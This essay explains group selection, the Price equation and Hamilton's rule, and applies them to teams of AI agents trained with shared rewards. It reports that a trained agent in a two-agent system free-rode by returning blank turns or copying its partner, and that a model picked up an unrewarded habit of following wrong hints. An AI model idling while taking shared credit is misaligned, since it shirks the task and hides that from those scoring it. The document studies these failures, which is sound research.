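# Group Selection in Populations of AI Agents: When Groups Act as One Organism and When Defection Inside Them Is Suppressed

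## Groups, selection and populations of AI agents

Group selection, or between-group selection, is change in how common a trait is because some groups leave more copies than others. Within-group selection is the change that occurs because some members of a group leave more copies than others in the same group. Multilevel selection theory considers both together, since they often have opposing effects. Biologists built the theory to explain why animals help their neighbours even when this puts the helpers at a disadvantage, but it applies to anything that varies, competes and leaves copies. Teams of AI agents now fit that description. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools and exchanging messages. Developers copy, select and retrain such agents together.

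Free-riding can appear even in a team of two agents. In a system called ReMA, one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and a second carries out the reasoning step by step. Both receive the same score, which depends only on the final answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that after training the second agent often returned blank turns or copied what the planner had written, leaving the planner to do almost all the work. This surprised them, because the agents take turns and an empty turn makes the later turns worse. The pair's score on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it.

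Suppose a developer has many such pairs, some diligent and some not, and wants to copy what works, either the best agents or the best teams. Samir Okasha's *Biological Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a table of payoffs that shows how different the results can be. Two helpful partners get 11 each, and two selfish partners get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish partner gets 20 and the helpful one gets nothing. The highest-scoring individual is therefore a selfish agent with a helpful partner, so copying the best agents fills the population with selfish ones. The highest-scoring pair is two helpful partners, with a total of 22 against 20 for a mixed pair and 10 for a selfish one, so copying the best teams fills the population with helpful agents. But the margin is only 2 points. If the selfish partner in a mixed pair got 23, the mixed pair would be the best team,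 and copying it would preserve the exploitation.

*Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (David Sloan Wilson, 2024) describes experiments in which the animal breeding scientist William Muir tried both procedures on hens. When he bred from the best layer in each group, the offspring were violent and laid fewer eggs, because the best layers had succeeded by bullying the rest. Breeding from the best groups instead produced docile birds and more eggs.

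### The vocabulary of selection

Selection needs variation, inheritance and a difference in success. Agents must differ in some trait, copies must resemble their originals, and the trait must affect how many times an agent is copied. For example, a developer who copies the most diligent agents makes the population more diligent only if agents differ in diligence and their copies inherit it.

An agent cooperates when it gives something up to benefit its group, and defects when it gains something by harming its group. Free-riding is sharing in the group's return without contributing to it. This is defection when the agent avoids a sacrifice or gains a score by idling. People who train AI teams call free-riding the "lazy agent" problem, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it among five recurrent failures.

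None of these words implies a motive. Okasha explains that biologists call an act altruistic based only on its consequences for reproduction, so sterile worker ants count as altruists. His example of the conflict is the vervet monkey. A monkey that gives an alarm call warns the others but draws the predator's attention to itself, while a silent monkey hears the warnings without taking that risk. Silent monkeys therefore do better within a troop, but a troop with many callers survives better than one with few.

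### How group selection fell and returned

In 1871, Darwin observed that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe but give the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (Wilson and Wilson, 2008) takes this passage as its starting point. The founders of population genetics understood Darwin's distinction and doubted that selection between groups mattered much. Many ecologists and students of animal behaviour in the following decades were less careful and assumed that natural selection produces whatever is good for the species.

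In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own numbers to avoid exhausting their food. He knew that such restraint would require selection between groups, and that selection within groups would often oppose it. But he assumed that selection between groups would usually be stronger, and he interpreted a wide range of social behaviour on that assumption without comparing the two in any particular case.

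Wynne-Edwards's critics pointed out that an unrestrained breeder in a restrained population leaves more offspring than its neighbours, and its offspring do the same. Since individuals reproduce much faster than groups die out and replace one another, restraint is likely to vanish long before the group suffers from its loss. Richard Dawkins later called this "subversion from within". John Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, contrasted Wynne-Edwards's idea with one from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, that a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith recalled a long evening's talk in Oxford at which he and three colleagues agreed that Wynne-Edwards was interesting but wrong and that Hamilton was right, and from which the term "kin selection" came.

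In his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, George C. Williams made two claims that later readers tended to conflate. The theoretical claim was that an adaptation of the group requires selection between groups, and that selection within groups tends to undermine it. The empirical claim was that selection between groups is almost always too weak to matter, so group adaptations "do not, in fact, exist". For decades most evolutionary biologists accepted both. Wilson, who spent a career arguing against the empirical claim, now defends the theoretical one, which he calls Williams' Rule. He also points out that Williams came to accept group selection for a few traits, including the virulence of diseases.

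The revival of group selection started from a model that Wilson published in 1975. Earlier models had assumed that groups were fixed in space and almost sealed off from one another, so altruism could take over a group only by chance. These models worked only with small groups, little migration and frequent extinction, a combination most biologists thought rare. Wilson's model, reprinted in the thesis *A Theory of Group Selection* (Wilson, 1976), started instead from how animals move during their life cycles. A caterpillar lives on one or a few plants, while the butterfly it becomes ranges over whole fields. Animals therefore feed, compete and escape predators in small local sets, which Wilson called trait-groups, and then disperse and mix.

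Wilson illustrated the process with two trait-groups, one with 75% alarm-callers and the other with 25%. To work through an example with invented survival rates, suppose each group has 100 members. In the group with more callers, 80% of callers and 88% of silent members survive, leaving 60 callers and 22 silent members. Predators kill more of the other group, where 40% of callers and 48% of silent members survive, leaving 10 callers and 36 silent members. The callers' share falls within both groups, from 75% to 73% and from 25% to 22%, but it rises from 50% to 55% across the two groups combined because most of the survivors come from the group with more callers.

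If the groups then stayed apart, the gain would be lost, because silent members would keep outreproducing callers within each group until no callers remained. In Wilson's model, everyone leaves, reproduces and settles into new groups, so the next round starts from the higher overall share of callers. This works without any group going extinct or any trait taking over a group by chance, conditions that Maynard Smith's otherwise similar model had seemed to require. The strength of group selection depends mainly on how much the groups differ in composition. Wilson concluded that pure individual selection and pure group selection are the two ends of a continuum, with real populations in between.

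In 1994, Wilson and the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober brought the argument to a wider audience in *Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral sciences*. They argued that a group, like an individual, can be a vehicle of selection, meaning that its success or failure determines which genes are passed on.

Okasha reports that the newer group selection has proved mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases. Wilson had already conceded much of this in the thesis, which says that the model explains no trait that kin selection could not. The remaining dispute is mostly about which way of accounting for selection is clearer, and whether the newer theory is the one that Williams rejected. Under either theory, altruism can evolve only if its benefits go to other altruists more often than they would by chance. In nature this usually happens because altruists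 help their relatives, but it can have any other cause.

### What an AI agent is made of

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that turn text into probabilities for what comes next. The weights determine the model's policy, which is how probable each action is in each situation. For an agent, the situation is its context, the text it has to work from. The context begins with a prompt, which sets out the task and often a role, and grows as the agent works and receives messages and tool results. The weights normally stay fixed during the work, so the agent's memory of a job is text, either in its context or in files it can write and reread.

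Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, built organisations of AI agents. One model with 120 billion weights plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The chief executive reads the task, decides on roles such as "Data Engineer", writes a description of each, and can hire and fire. Since every agent runs on the same weights, a data engineer differs from an analyst only in its context and in the tools the chief executive allows it. The agents post to message channels, keep longer documents in a shared archive, and can read one another's full working record. When an agent's context is nearly full, a summary replaces the older part.

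Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights based on its attempts at a task. The record of an attempt is called a rollout. A program or another model gives each rollout a reward, and the training procedure subtracts a baseline from it, commonly the average reward over several attempts at the same task. The result is called the advantage. Training makes the actions in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If the average is 0.5, for example, a reward of 0.8 gives a positive advantage and a reward of 0.2 gives a negative one. Researchers call the set of attempts being compared a "group", which can be confusing because these are separate attempts scored against each other, not the work of agents cooperating on a task.

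In Avalon-M1, a whole team produces each rollout. Zarov and colleagues add up the members' rewards in each rollout, compare rollouts (16 at a time on most tasks), and apply one advantage to everything the team wrote. This scheme is called shared reward because every member gets the same score for the team's result. The alternative, per-agent credit, gives each member a separate score based on its own reward or its estimated contribution.

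The resemblance to natural selection can be stated mathematically. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible outputs as a population in which each training step makes some more frequent and others less. The average level of any trait in that population then follows the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology. A trait can spread even if it is not itself rewarded. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint on the test questions.

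Developers, and sometimes the agents themselves, can copy or alter several parts of such a system, and each part can carry a trait such as idleness or care:

- Weights are a file, which a developer can duplicate exactly. A training step changes every agent that runs on them. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights of their organisations to a gene pool, in which training reinforces the roles that succeed.
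- Prompts shape behaviour without touching the weights. When Zhang and colleagues added an instruction against trivial replies to ReMA, the score rose from 74.4 to 75.6, though the second agent still had less influence than before training.
- Memories pass between agents as text. A shortcut that one agent records in an archive or a summary is there for any later reader to repeat.
- A whole team has a roster, a division of roles and a stock of shared files, and a developer can start new teams from the one that did best. Some teams have much less to hand on. The agents in *s$^3$* (2026) are identical and start with no imposed structure, so any division of labour has to emerge from the messages they send.

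Selection can act at different levels on different parts of the same team. Members of an Avalon-M1 organisation have identical weights, so selection among them cannot favour one member's weights over another's. It can act on their prompts, which differ, because the chief executive can dismiss one specialist and keep another. ReMA's two agents also share their weights, so although the idle agent was free-riding, it did not displace a diligent rival the way a silent monkey's descendants displace monkeys that call. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the idleness to a term in the training formula that favours conversations with fewer turns, since an idle partner makes a conversation shorter.

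### Three claims about groups

People may make three different claims about a successful group of animals or artificial agents. The first is that cooperation has increased. The second is that something suppresses defection inside the group. The third and strongest is that the group is itself an adapted unit, whose members' behaviour serves the group's success much as organs serve an animal.

Cooperation can increase even when nothing suppresses defection. In Wilson's example, callers become more common overall while silent members increase their share of both groups. Cooperation can also increase without making the group an adapted unit, since a trait-group with more callers is still a loose collection of individuals that breaks up at the next dispersal.

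Biologists and philosophers have made the same distinctions in their own terms. Wilson and Wilson separate "altruism" from "organism" because a superorganism, such as an ant colony, requires more than the evolution of a single trait. Elisabeth Lloyd, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), distinguishes the entity that selection acts on from the entity that has adaptations, and regards confusing the two as the most common error in reading models of selection. In her example, dark peppered moths became more common as their surroundings changed, but selection only shifted the proportions of existing forms and produced no new design. A group can likewise undergo selection without acquiring a design of its own.

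Conflict also needs its own measure. *Contextual organismality* follows the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann in defining an organism-like entity as one whose parts have high cooperation and low conflict. The formal account of organisms builds on these two measures. Whether a group counts as an organism may change with conditions. For example, single-celled microbes that normally compete will build a fruiting body together when starving, and only some of them disperse from it and survive.

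A rising score does not show that an AI team is cooperating more, because its members may have become better at the task. The score can also stay steady when some members have stopped contributing. Zhang and colleagues detected idleness in ReMA by blocking the model's attention to one agent's turn and measuring how much the next turn changed. By that measure, the second agent's influence had fallen far below the planner's, while the team's score had changed by 0.6 points.

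## When cooperation spreads: selection between groups against selection within them

Cooperators can lose ground inside every group and still become more common overall, as the alarm-callers did in Wilson's example. Whether this happens depends on how much cooperating hurts the agent, how much it helps the group, and how unevenly cooperators are spread among the groups. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972, shows how these factors combine.

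### The Price equation for individuals and for groups

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from definitions alone. Before a round of copying, agent i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has a trait value zᵢ, which here is 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so the average of z is the share of cooperators. After the round, the copies of agent i make up a share qᵢ′ of the new population. Its relative fitness wᵢ is qᵢ′/qᵢ, the factor by which its share changed. Relative fitness always averages 1 because both sets of shares add up to 1.

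Copies may differ from their original, so write their average trait as zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new population average is then

Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ).

Subtracting the old average, Σ qᵢzᵢ, leaves

change in average z = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ.

The bracket contains the average of w × z minus the average of z. Since w averages 1, this is the same as the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, which is the definition of a covariance. Writing E for an average over the population gives the Price equation:

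change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term is the effect of imperfect transmission, and it is zero if every copy has the same trait as its original.

To bring in groups, Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, lets i stand for a whole group. Let W be the average relative fitness of a group's members and Z its share of cooperators. The equation keeps its form:

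change in average z = Cov(W, Z) + E(W × ΔZ).

Cov(W, Z) is selection between groups, with each group weighted by its size. The last term now has a different meaning, because a group's share of cooperators can change even if every copy is perfect. It changes whenever some members leave more copies than others. Applying the equation again inside a group shows that W × ΔZ equals the covariance of w and z among that group's members. With perfect copying, therefore,

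change in average z = Cov(W, Z) between groups + average Cov(w, z) within groups.

Copies are often easier to count than shares. If w is the number of copies an agent leaves, the right-hand side has to be divided by the average number of copies per agent.

### The condition for cooperation to spread

Suppose an agent leaves this many copies:

w = w₀ − c × (own cooperation) + b × (group's average cooperation).

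Every agent starts from a baseline of w₀ copies. A cooperator gives up c copies and adds b copies to its group's total, which all members, including the cooperator, share equally.

Averaging this formula over a group gives w₀ + (b − c)Z. Groups therefore gain b − c in average fitness for each unit of Z, and the covariance between groups is (b − c) × between-group variance. Within a group, all members receive the same benefit and differ only in whether they pay the cost. The covariance there is −c × within-group variance. Putting the two together,

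average w × change in average z = (b − c) × between-group variance − c × within-group variance.

Cooperation spreads when the right-hand side is positive, that is, when

(b − c) × between-group variance > c × within-group variance.

If c is zero, so is the right-hand side of this condition, and any difference between groups is enough for cooperation to spread. If b is no greater than c, cooperation cannot spread however the groups are arranged, because cooperators bring their groups no net benefit.

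The condition has a shorter form. Adding c × between-group variance to both sides gives b × between-group variance > c × total variance. Relatedness, r, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, so dividing by the total variance gives

r × b > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection theory. Hamilton first took r to measure family ties. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that r is more generally the share of variance that lies among groups, and that family ties are only one thing that can raise it. Culture, pressure to conform, or a disease that members catch from one another can also make a group's members alike. Agents that read and repeat one another's notes in a shared archive could similarly come to resemble their team-mates.

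### Two groups, worked through

Suppose there are two groups of 100 agents, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%, and let w₀ = 1, b = 3 and c = 1. In the first group, everyone receives a benefit of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so a cooperator leaves 1 − 1 + 2.4 = 2.4 copies and a defector leaves 3.4. In the second group, the benefit is 0.6.

| | Cooperators before | Copies per cooperator | Copies per defector | Cooperators among all copies | Cooperators after |
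|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 192 of 260 | 73.8% |
| Second group | 20% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 12 of 140 | 8.6% |
| Both together | 50% | 2.04 | 1.96 | 204 of 400 | 51% |

Each defector leaves one more copy than each cooperator in the same group, so the cooperators' share falls in both groups. Their share of the whole population rises because the first group leaves 260 copies and the second only 140.

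The condition gives the same answer. Each group's average is 0.3 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the between-group variance is 0.3² = 0.09. For a trait that is either 0 or 1, the variance inside a group is the share of cooperators times the share of defectors, which is 0.16 in both groups. Selection between groups contributes 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, and selection within them contributes −0.16. Dividing the sum, 0.02, by the average of 2 copies per agent gives 0.01, the rise of one percentage point.

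Relatedness here is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. This is the difference between the share of cooperators in the average cooperator's group (68%) and in the average defector's group (32%). The first share is higher because most cooperators are in the first group. Having more cooperators in their groups gives cooperators an average of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 more copies than defectors, while cooperating reduces their own copies by 1. Their net advantage is 0.08, the difference between 2.04 and 1.96 in the bottom row.

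The margin is thin, since with the same groups and the same cost, cooperation would decline if b were below about 2.78. Faulty copying that turned just 2% of the cooperators' copies into defectors would also leave the overall share of cooperators almost exactly where it began. The result covers a single round, and what happens over many rounds depends on whether and how the groups re-form.

### Variance is one ingredient of selection

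In the example above, cooperation spreads even though groups differ from one another less (0.09) than members differ within them (0.16). This contradicts a popular version of the theory, which holds that cooperation can spread only if groups differ more from one another than members do within them.

Price showed that selection equals variance multiplied by a slope, the extra fitness that comes with each extra unit of the trait. Between groups the slope is b − c, and within groups it is −c. Discover's *selection on many levels* gives a common reason for doubting group selection, which is that most populations vary far less between groups than within them, and that the response to selection is proportional to variation. This argument leaves out the slopes. The two variances can be compared directly only if the slopes are the same size, which happens when b = 2c. In terms of relatedness, between-group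 variance is the larger when r is above 1/2, whereas cooperation needs r to be above c/b.

When b is more than 2c, as in the example, cooperation can spread even if between-group variance is well below within-group variance. It can fail to spread when between-group variance is the larger of the two if b is less than 2c. Suppose the two groups have 90% and 10% cooperators, and b is 1.5. Between-group variance is 0.16 and within-group variance is 0.09, but the slope between groups is only 0.5. Selection between groups contributes 0.08 and selection within them contributes −0.09, so the overall share of cooperators falls from 50% to 49.2%.

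Wilson's own writings do not make the popular claim. The simplification may come from the emphasis on variation between trait-groups in Wilson's 1975 paper, but that paper's abstract sets no threshold. Wilson and Wilson describe evolutionary change as the sum of two vectors, selection within groups and selection between them, and say that relatedness matters because it increases the variation among groups. Their slogan concerns who wins: "Selfishness beats altruism within single groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." In his 2017 essay on human culture, *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, David Sloan Wilson calls differences among groups the raw material of selection and adds that warfare can turn small differences into large ones in survival. In other words, warfare can steepen the slope relating group differences to survival.

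Other researchers have found similar conditions. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* recommends an inequality that compares the ratio of cost to benefit with the relative amount of variation between groups. The inequality comes from a model by Rogers in which groups grow or shrink by migration. *Phenotypic and Evolutionary Consequences of Social Behaviours* finds that the strength of interaction among group members determines whether variance between groups or within them matters more. Near a critical strength, small differences in composition can produce large differences in group fitness, and selection between groups becomes much stronger than selection within them.

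*Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016) simulates 400 agents in 20 groups. Each agent decides how much to contribute to a common pot, which grows by some factor before all members of the group share it equally. Agents reproduce within their group in proportion to what they earn. Some groups also fight, and the winner's offspring take over the loser's site. The chance of winning rises steeply with a group's average contribution, and a group that averages more than 0.1 above its opponent, on a scale from 0 to 1, is certain to win. The average contribution started at 0.5, fell below 0.1 within 20 generations, and then climbed to about 0.8. Meanwhile, variance within groups fell from about 0.12 to 0.04, and variance between groups rose from almost nothing to 0.12.

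Zhang and Perc use these variances to represent the strength of selection at each level. This works for following a single simulation over time, because the rules of combat stay the same, but it would mislead in a comparison with a population whose groups fight less often or less decisively. The recovery also depended on which strategies were available to the agents. Cooperation never became established when each agent could only contribute a fixed amount. It did when agents could respond to their group's average contribution, and the strategy that took over contributes nothing until the others' average passes one half.

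The variance must also be in traits that copies inherit. A team may look diligent only because it had an easy task, and copying its members will then not make the next teams diligent. Goodnight therefore multiplies selection at each level by heritability, the degree to which offspring resemble their parents in the trait. Hamilton's original rule assumed perfect inheritance at both levels. But a group's behaviour can depend on how particular members interact, and this may pass to the next generation more reliably than a single member's behaviour. Goodnight concludes that altruism can then evolve even when selection against it is stronger than selection for it. This difference in heritability would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation.

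### Groups formed at random

If chance alone decides who is in which group, groups still differ a little, as hands of cards do. Suppose a share p of all agents cooperate and each group has n members drawn at random from a large population. The variance of a single agent's trait is p(1 − p), and the variance of an average over n independent agents is p(1 − p)/n. Dividing one by the other gives

r = 1/n.

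Cooperation therefore spreads in random groups only if b/n > c. A cooperator adds b copies to a total that n members share equally, so its own share is b/n, which must exceed the c copies it gives up by cooperating.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation spreads in random pairs, where a cooperator gets back 1.5 from its own contribution, but not in random groups of four, where it gets back 0.75. In random groups of 20, b would have to be more than 20 times c. The public goods game, which Zhang and Perc use, never meets such a condition, because the factor that multiplies contributions is by definition smaller than the number of players. A contributor therefore always gets back less from its own contribution than it put in.

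Even a cooperator that gets back what it contributes does worse than a defector beside it. In a mixed pair with b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator gains 0.5 over the baseline and the defector gains 1.5. Biologists disagree about whether to call this altruism. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* uses Wilson's distinction between weak and strong altruism. Weak altruism leaves the altruist worse off only relative to its group-mates, and it can spread in randomly formed groups. Strong altruism leaves the altruist worse off in absolute terms, and it spreads only if altruists meet one another more often than they would by chance.

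One formula covers both kinds. Let ρ be the correlation between the traits of two different members of the same group, which is zero if groups form at random. Then r = 1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n, and the condition r × b > c becomes

b/n + ρ × b(n − 1)/n > c.

The left side adds the benefit the cooperator gets back to the benefit the other members get, with the others' benefit weighted by how closely they resemble the cooperator. If the benefit goes entirely to others, the b/n term disappears and random groups don't help cooperation. Wilson and Wilson likewise note that r can be positive even in random groups if individuals benefit everyone in the group, including themselves.

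Groups can also be more mixed than they would be by chance. If a developer always pairs a diligent agent with an idle one, perhaps to keep the teams even, ρ is −1 and r is zero. Every pair has the same makeup, and diligence declines however much it helps the pair.

### Contextual analysis

Besides the Price equation, another way to divide selection between levels is contextual analysis, which the biologists Heisler and Damuth proposed in 1987. It regresses each individual's fitness on both its own trait and the average trait of its group. The slope on the individual's own trait measures individual selection, and the slope on the group's average measures group selection, each with the other variable held constant.

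For the fitness formula used here, the slopes are −c and b. Individual selection contributes −c × total variance, and group selection contributes b × between-group variance. The sum is the same as before, but the split is different. A group with more cooperators has more members bearing the cost, which lowers the group's average fitness. The Price equation includes that part of the cost in the between-group term, while contextual analysis assigns the entire cost to individual selection.

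Both methods show selection between groups favouring cooperation, but they give different results in other cases. Suppose that agents are grouped into teams but work alone, and that a skilled agent leaves one more copy than an unskilled one, whoever its team-mates are. Goodnight calls this hard selection. The Price equation counts it as selection between groups, because teams with more skilled members leave more copies. Contextual analysis does not, because team-mates don't affect an agent's success.

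The reverse happens under soft selection, where every group leaves the same number of copies and its members compete to be among those copied. A developer would be applying soft selection by copying a fixed number of agents from each team, favouring the most skilled. Since all groups do equally well, selection between groups is zero in the Price equation. But skilled team-mates reduce an agent's chances of being copied, and under contextual analysis this is group selection against skill.

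The table gives each term's contribution in the three cases, for the two groups with shares of 80% and 20%. The figures have not been divided by average fitness.

| Case | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (b = 3, c = 1) | +0.18 | −0.16 | +0.27 | −0.25 | +0.02 |
| Skill, hard selection | +0.09 | +0.16 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
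| Skill, soft selection | 0 | +0.16 | −0.09 | +0.25 | +0.16 |

Goodnight regards the contextual results as correct in all three cases. On this view, groups under soft selection have equal output because group selection cancels the gains from individual selection. Gardner objects that in contextual analysis the individual remains the unit of selection and individual fitness the measure of success, so the group selection it measures is not group selection in the traditional sense.

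If between-group selection means that some groups leave more copies than others, Gardner is right about soft selection, which by design has no such differences. But the same definition counts hard selection as partly between groups, even though the groups do nothing. Contextual analysis is better for predicting what would happen if someone rearranged the groups. If the developer reshuffled all the agents into large random teams, so that the teams hardly differed, the total for skill under hard selection would stay at +0.25, while the total for cooperation would fall from +0.02 to −0.25. Both results can be calculated from the contextual slopes. The Price equation's between-group terms, +0.09 and +0.18, do not show that only the total for cooperation depends on the grouping.

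Contextual analysis also works without clear boundaries between groups. Goodnight describes a field study in which Stevens and colleagues applied it to jewelweed, which grows in continuous stands. They measured each plant's surroundings only within 25 centimetres, because neighbours farther away had little influence on its fitness. Larger plants produced more of the closed, self-pollinating flowers, but plants with larger neighbours produced fewer, and the two effects were roughly equal in size. This is close to soft selection, and it fits farmers' observation that a field yields about the same over a wide range of planting densities.

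### Whether kin selection and group selection are equivalent

Kin selection theory divides the same covariance using another regression, on an individual's own trait and that of its social partners. The slopes are −c and b, and r measures how well an individual's trait predicts its partners'. This is the contextual regression with partners in place of the group. Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection describe the same process, and that biologists' fierce, decades-long debate was "largely over nothing".

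Hamilton had presented kin selection as an alternative to group selection, but he changed his mind in the 1970s after reading Price's work. Wilson and Wilson recount that when Hamilton rewrote his theory using the Price equation, he saw that selection works against altruists within families too, and that altruists spread only because families with more of them contribute more to the next generation. The conditions he had derived for altruism to spread were still correct.

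Researchers still disagree about how far the equivalence extends. In a 2017 essay, David Sloan Wilson accepts it only for a core of simple models in which effects add up, and argues that multilevel selection becomes the more practical method as models grow more complex. Gardner replies to the related objection that Hamilton's rule assumes effects add up. Selection always equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line times the variance, even when the line fits the data badly, so the rule holds for any relationship between trait and fitness.

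Both positions are defensible, as Okasha's payoffs illustrate (11 each for a helpful pair, 5 each for a selfish pair, and in a mixed pair 20 for the selfish agent and 0 for the helpful one). Being helpful costs 5 with a selfish partner (5 − 0) and 9 with a helpful one (20 − 11), so the cost c has no single value. Suppose a fraction r of agents meet their own type and the rest meet partners at random. When helpful agents are rare, they average 11r against 5 for selfish agents, so they spread if r is above 0.45. When selfish agents are rare, they average 20 − 15r against 11 for helpful agents, so helpfulness keeps spreading only if r is above 0.6. At r = 0.5, helpful agents would spread when rare but never take over completely. Hamilton's rule gives the right answer in every round, as Gardner says, if b and c are recalculated each time. The values from one round do not predict where the population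 will end up.

The latest survey of the dispute suggests that most researchers who model group selection hold a qualified view. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, October 2026) reviewed 94 studies, of which 68 discussed equivalence in substance. In 39 of these, the answer depended on the case or the assumptions. Another 14 accepted that the mathematics is equivalent but held that the explanations differ. Only 12 affirmed equivalence without such a qualification, and 3 rejected it. Studies mainly about explaining adaptations affirmed equivalence more often (7 of 19) than studies mainly about how populations change (3 of 23).

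These counts do not represent evolutionary biology as a whole. The search covered titles and keywords and included only studies that dealt explicitly with group or multilevel selection. It therefore missed most work that uses kin selection without mentioning groups, and researchers who do that work may be more willing to accept equivalence or may see no need to discuss it. One person made all the classifications. Still, the review shows why people can agree about the algebra and continue to disagree. Martins and Nomura distinguish mathematical equivalence from equivalence in the predictions models make and in the causes they identify, and three quarters of the discussions mixed more than one of these.

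### Whether the equation identifies causes

Everyone in this debate agrees that the Price equation is true. Van Veelen and colleagues liken it to a footballer's explanation that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, which is correct but uninformative. Gardner answers that the explanation would be informative to a child learning what the game is about. The equation defines selection, but predicting selection requires a model of how traits affect success. In the calculations above, that model is the fitness formula with b and c, and the Price equation only sorts its consequences into two terms.

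Those terms may not correspond to two causes. *The Evolution of Altruism* (Gildenhuys, 2003) argues that Sober and Wilson's best-known model needs neither a force of group selection nor a value for group fitness. The two-group example can be read the same way. Cooperators leave 2.04 copies on average and defectors 1.96, and these averages are enough to show that cooperators spread, without any reference to selection between groups.

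Sober and Wilson use the term "averaging fallacy" for concluding that group selection played no part because cooperators did better on average. Averaging discards the information needed to tell. For example, many combinations of selection within and between groups could raise a gene from 10% to 12% of a population. In a 2017 essay, Wilson identifies the fallacy in a debate at Harvard, where the evolutionary psychologist Max Krasnow explained the punishment of cheats as a way of defending one's personal interest. Wilson replies that punishers do worse than group members who leave the punishing to others, so punishment needs selection between groups to spread. This is a sound defence against anyone who uses averages to rule out group selection, but it does not establish that the between-group term is a cause. Under hard selection, that term is positive even though group membership has no effect.

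Doebeli, Ispolatov and Simon (2017), in *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, propose a stricter test. They regard the Price equation as an account of a single generation in which only individuals reproduce. They argue that just as selection among individuals requires individuals to be born and die, selection among groups requires groups to do so, for example by splitting and going extinct. A trait evolves by group selection if it disappears from the model when those group events are switched off. When cooperators benefit only from living in clusters, Doebeli and colleagues call it individual selection in a structured environment.

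The two-group example contains no group selection by their test, because only individual agents leave copies. It does contain group selection by Wilson's definition, because one group contributes 260 agents to the next round and the other 140. Many biologists use separate names for the two ideas. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* describes them as MLS1, in which the group is a setting that affects its members' success, and MLS2, in which the group itself reproduces and has its own fitness. The condition r × b > c, as derived here, belongs to MLS1. So does copying individual agents according to scores that depend partly on their team, while a developer who copies whole teams is closer to MLS2.

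Martins and Nomura take a middle position: the equation can identify causes when its terms match the process that produced the data. Most modellers already use such partitions to explain causes. Of the 78 studies whose main aim Martins and Nomura could classify, 46 did so and only 5 used a partition mainly for bookkeeping. No method guarantees the match. Contextual analysis can also go wrong, for instance if a developer gives better tools to the teams with more cooperators. The regression would then attribute the effect of the tools to cooperation, and b would be too high. An experiment that changes the make-up of teams while keeping their tools the same could separate the two effects.

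## How groups form and reproduce, and experiments that bred whole groups

Cooperators gained one percentage point in the two-group example, where one group started with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. If the groups then stay apart and their members keep leaving copies by the same formula, the overall gain lasts one more round and then reverses.

| Rounds completed | Cooperators in first group | Cooperators in second group | Cooperators overall |
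|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.8% | 8.6% | 51% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 1.9% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 44.8% | under 0.1% | 42.5% |
| 6 | 18.5% | under 0.1% | 18.2% |
| 8 | 1.5% | under 0.1% | 1.5% |

The overall share rises at first because the first group outgrows the second. But by the fourth round the first group contains 95% of all agents, so differences between the groups can no longer offset the defectors' gains inside it. With this formula, defectors eventually take over any set of groups that never re-form, as long as cooperating puts an agent at a disadvantage within its group and every group contains at least one defector. A group of only cooperators would stay that way and outgrow the others, but a single defector that arose in it or joined it would start the same decline.

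Cooperation lasts only if something keeps making the groups different from one another. Shuffling all the agents into random new groups of 100 after every round would leave the groups so alike that b would have to exceed 100 times c for cooperation to last.

### Founding groups from a few members

A handful of founders rarely matches the average of the population they came from, so small founding groups differ from one another by chance. Maynard Smith used such groups in his 1964 critique of Wynne-Edwards, where he imagined mice that live in haystacks. A single fertilised female settles each haystack. She brings four copies of a gene, two of her own and two from her mate, and each copy is either the docile or the aggressive form. Her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population and settle new haystacks. Aggressive mice displace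 docile ones inside a haystack, but a haystack with only docile mice produces more offspring.

In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, David Sloan Wilson objects to Maynard Smith's assumption that a single copy of the aggressive gene among the four founding copies would eliminate docility from the haystack before the mice left.

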